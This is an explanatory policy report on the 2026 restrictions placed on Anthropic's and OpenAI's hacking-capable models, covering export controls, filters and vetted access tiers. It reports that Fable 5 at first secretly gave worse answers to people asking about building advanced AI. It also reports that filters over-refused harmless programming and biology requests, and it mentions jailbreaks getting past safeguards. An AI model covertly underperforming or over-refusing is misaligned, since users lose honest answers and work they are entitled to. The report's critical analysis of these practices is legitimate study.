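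On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreigner, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

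Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. If those tests are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after the shutdown.

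The government has explained its side in less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Lutnick's letter had not specified the concern either, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's tests with those the government says it ran.

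The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. The order was meant to protect national security, but it also affected the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

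To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

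The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on 26 June after talks with officials, then released them more widely in July. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step but said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default.

Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the June executive order. The order is formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part has reason to expect a letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for new models, but he told a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation meant more security.

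### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on a law that lets the Commerce Department temporarily control new technology essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation.

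Export controls are legally difficult to apply to Fable because its users receive only its answers, not the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

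The government could reply that access lets a foreign company copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answers this by comparing AI models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code counts as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answer an export.

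The letter was also much broader than the regulation behind it, which concerns particular countries and military intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' hacking skills gave the department real grounds to worry about foreign spies, but they knew of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. Lawfare, a legal publication, was less critical and considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

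An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The legal question of whether online access is an export still matters because almost every American AI company sells such access. If it is an export, the department could send the same kind of letter to any of them.

### Chinese models and two kinds of export control

On 22 June, with Mythos 5 still switched off, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. They expected advanced AI to transform both attack and defence and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). This forecast, from officials with no AI model to sell, was close to the one Clark made in April.

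GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, had drawn wide attention the weekend before. Some security specialists thought its arrival made the American restrictions badly timed. Alex Stamos said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off left and right", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In the same article, a security researcher worried that people without access to the best American models would be less able to anticipate what Chinese models could soon do.

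Washington had few good options for dealing with such models. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) describes two that officials were discussing by July. One was to label Chinese models a supply-chain risk, as the government had labelled Anthropic, to discourage government contractors from using them. This might protect contractors from censorship or hidden back doors in the models, but it would not stop criminals from hacking with GLM-5.2.

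The other option, tighter controls on computer chips, could slow the next Chinese model but would not affect those already released. American AI companies might welcome them, but the chipmaker Nvidia wanted looser controls, arguing that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Albergotti thought neither option dealt with distillation, which the AI companies regard as theft and have not managed to stop.

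In October, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or continually alters malicious software, and would restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Chinese officials cited the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Lutnick's concern was similar, although each government was trying to keep such tools from the other's hackers.

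The draft defines exports differently from Lutnick's letter. It would cover a company that installs a restricted model overseas but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The rules would therefore not restrict GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. How far they would limit later open-weight models depends on the final list and on how readily officials grant licences.

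### From selected partners to filters

Anthropic first controlled access by choosing users one by one. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added 150 more, including companies that supply power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

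Hand-picking partners works for a few hundred organisations but not for millions of customers, so a week later Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, a filtered version of the same model, to the public.

The filters are smaller AI systems, called *classifiers*, that check requests and answers. Anthropic divides requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. A request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous, because both attackers and defenders make it, while a request for a chain of exploits is harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter should then unlock only these probably harmless requests or the milder ambiguous ones. Anthropic said the jailbreaks reported by the end of June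 had unlocked nothing worse.

This caution causes many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of every million programming requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to catch 99 malicious ones. When Fable 5 came back in July with its extra filter, users complained that it handled fewer programming tasks and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026).

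Filters also give a company power over what its customers do, which it can use for reasons other than safety. The Batch's *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes how Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to people who asked how to build advanced AI, without telling them. Anthropic still decides what to filter, but after angry protests from researchers, it changed the model to tell users when a filter steps in and either refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model.

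After the June shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they require from an attacker, and how easily someone else could discover them. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale could have given the government and Anthropic a shared basis for discussing the technique's severity before the models went offline.

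In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 to more people without letting them direct it. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have the model scan their own code, and security firms began building it into their products. Customers receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack.

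### Identity checks and tiers

Security professionals often need what the filters block. *Red teams*, for example, attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Anthropic and OpenAI both check who these users are and then relax the safeguards for them.

In the spring, OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, under what it called an "identity and trust-based framework". In August it divided the programme, now named Daybreak, into two tiers. Anthropic followed on 6 October with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

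| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
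| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Defense Access | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation that wants Red Team Access must carry out background checks on staff and show that its testers have a record of legitimate work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic generally keeps records of what members do to spot abuse. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference.

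These measures make misuse riskier for the user, but a thief can still take over an approved account, so both companies are tightening their login requirements. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September, and Anthropic will require logins that resist fake sign-in pages in every tier from 15 December.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers differ greatly in how much advanced security work they allow. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters, which helps with routine defence,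 but the model itself still refuses most red-team requests.

OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. It delayed its Astra model in August after tests showed critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By late November, Blue members got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faced the same safeguards as the general public on the newer GPT-6.2 models, according to OpenAI. Only Red members could loosen those safeguards, and even they needed separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red, so they gained less from approval with the newer models.

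Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In June it had trusted its filters enough to release a Mythos-class model to the public, so the pause suggests that it did not trust them enough to release the next models. In early December, approved security professionals could still apply for access to existing restricted models, including Mythos 5.2.

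### What the head start bought

Supporters of restricted access argue that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. The amount of time has varied by skill. Mythos Preview's lead at attacking simulated networks lasted just over three weeks, from its announcement on 7 April to AISI's report that GPT-5.5 performed about as well. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and AISI had quickly got past its safeguards. Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted longer. GLM-5.3 came fairly close when its weights were released on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement.

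Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms suggest that large companies made good use of those months, which benefits everyone who installs their updates. Open-source software benefited much less, and its backlog of unpatched flaws was still growing after GLM-5.3 came out. A longer head start would have done little to help overstretched volunteer maintainers unless somebody also paid for the repairs.

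Critics of restriction worry more about the organisations outside the programme. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, warned that small companies and local water and power agencies were less able than the largest companies to modernise their defences (Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*). Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said during the June shutdown that export controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

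The dates support part of this complaint. Anthropic opened applications for direct access to Mythos-class models on 6 October, more than five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. During those weeks, a criminal could run a strong hacking model without permission, while a small security firm outside Glasswing could not get direct access to Mythos. Customers on the Enterprise plan could scan their code with Mythos 5 from 21 August, but that was only a week before GLM-5.3's release.

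For most organisations, the disadvantage was smaller than it sounds. A water company needs Microsoft to find flaws in Windows and staff to install the patches; it does not usually search for those flaws itself. Organisations that write their own software could already search it for flaws with public models. Independent researchers and small security firms lost the most, because they compete with companies that had better tools and because they may have found it harder to prove that a suspected flaw was real.

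The objection to private control is stronger. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to the models they restrict, and both were considering selling shares to the public. OpenAI says that a purchase does not guarantee access, which removes the crudest form of favouritism, but the companies still choose which of their customers' competitors to approve.

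Anthropic has published some of its reasons for turning organisations down. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) mentions the laws of the country where an organisation works, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but they involve judgements about foreign governments that a company would not normally make. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and an applicant it rejects can only apply again after seven days.

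Government control did not work better in June, when a single letter cut off access for defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In April, it also suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and give places to small defenders who have no value as customers. The October tiers instead left most decisions with Anthropic and gave the US government a role in the highest tier, which is unlikely to reassure a hospital in a country that Washington distrusts.
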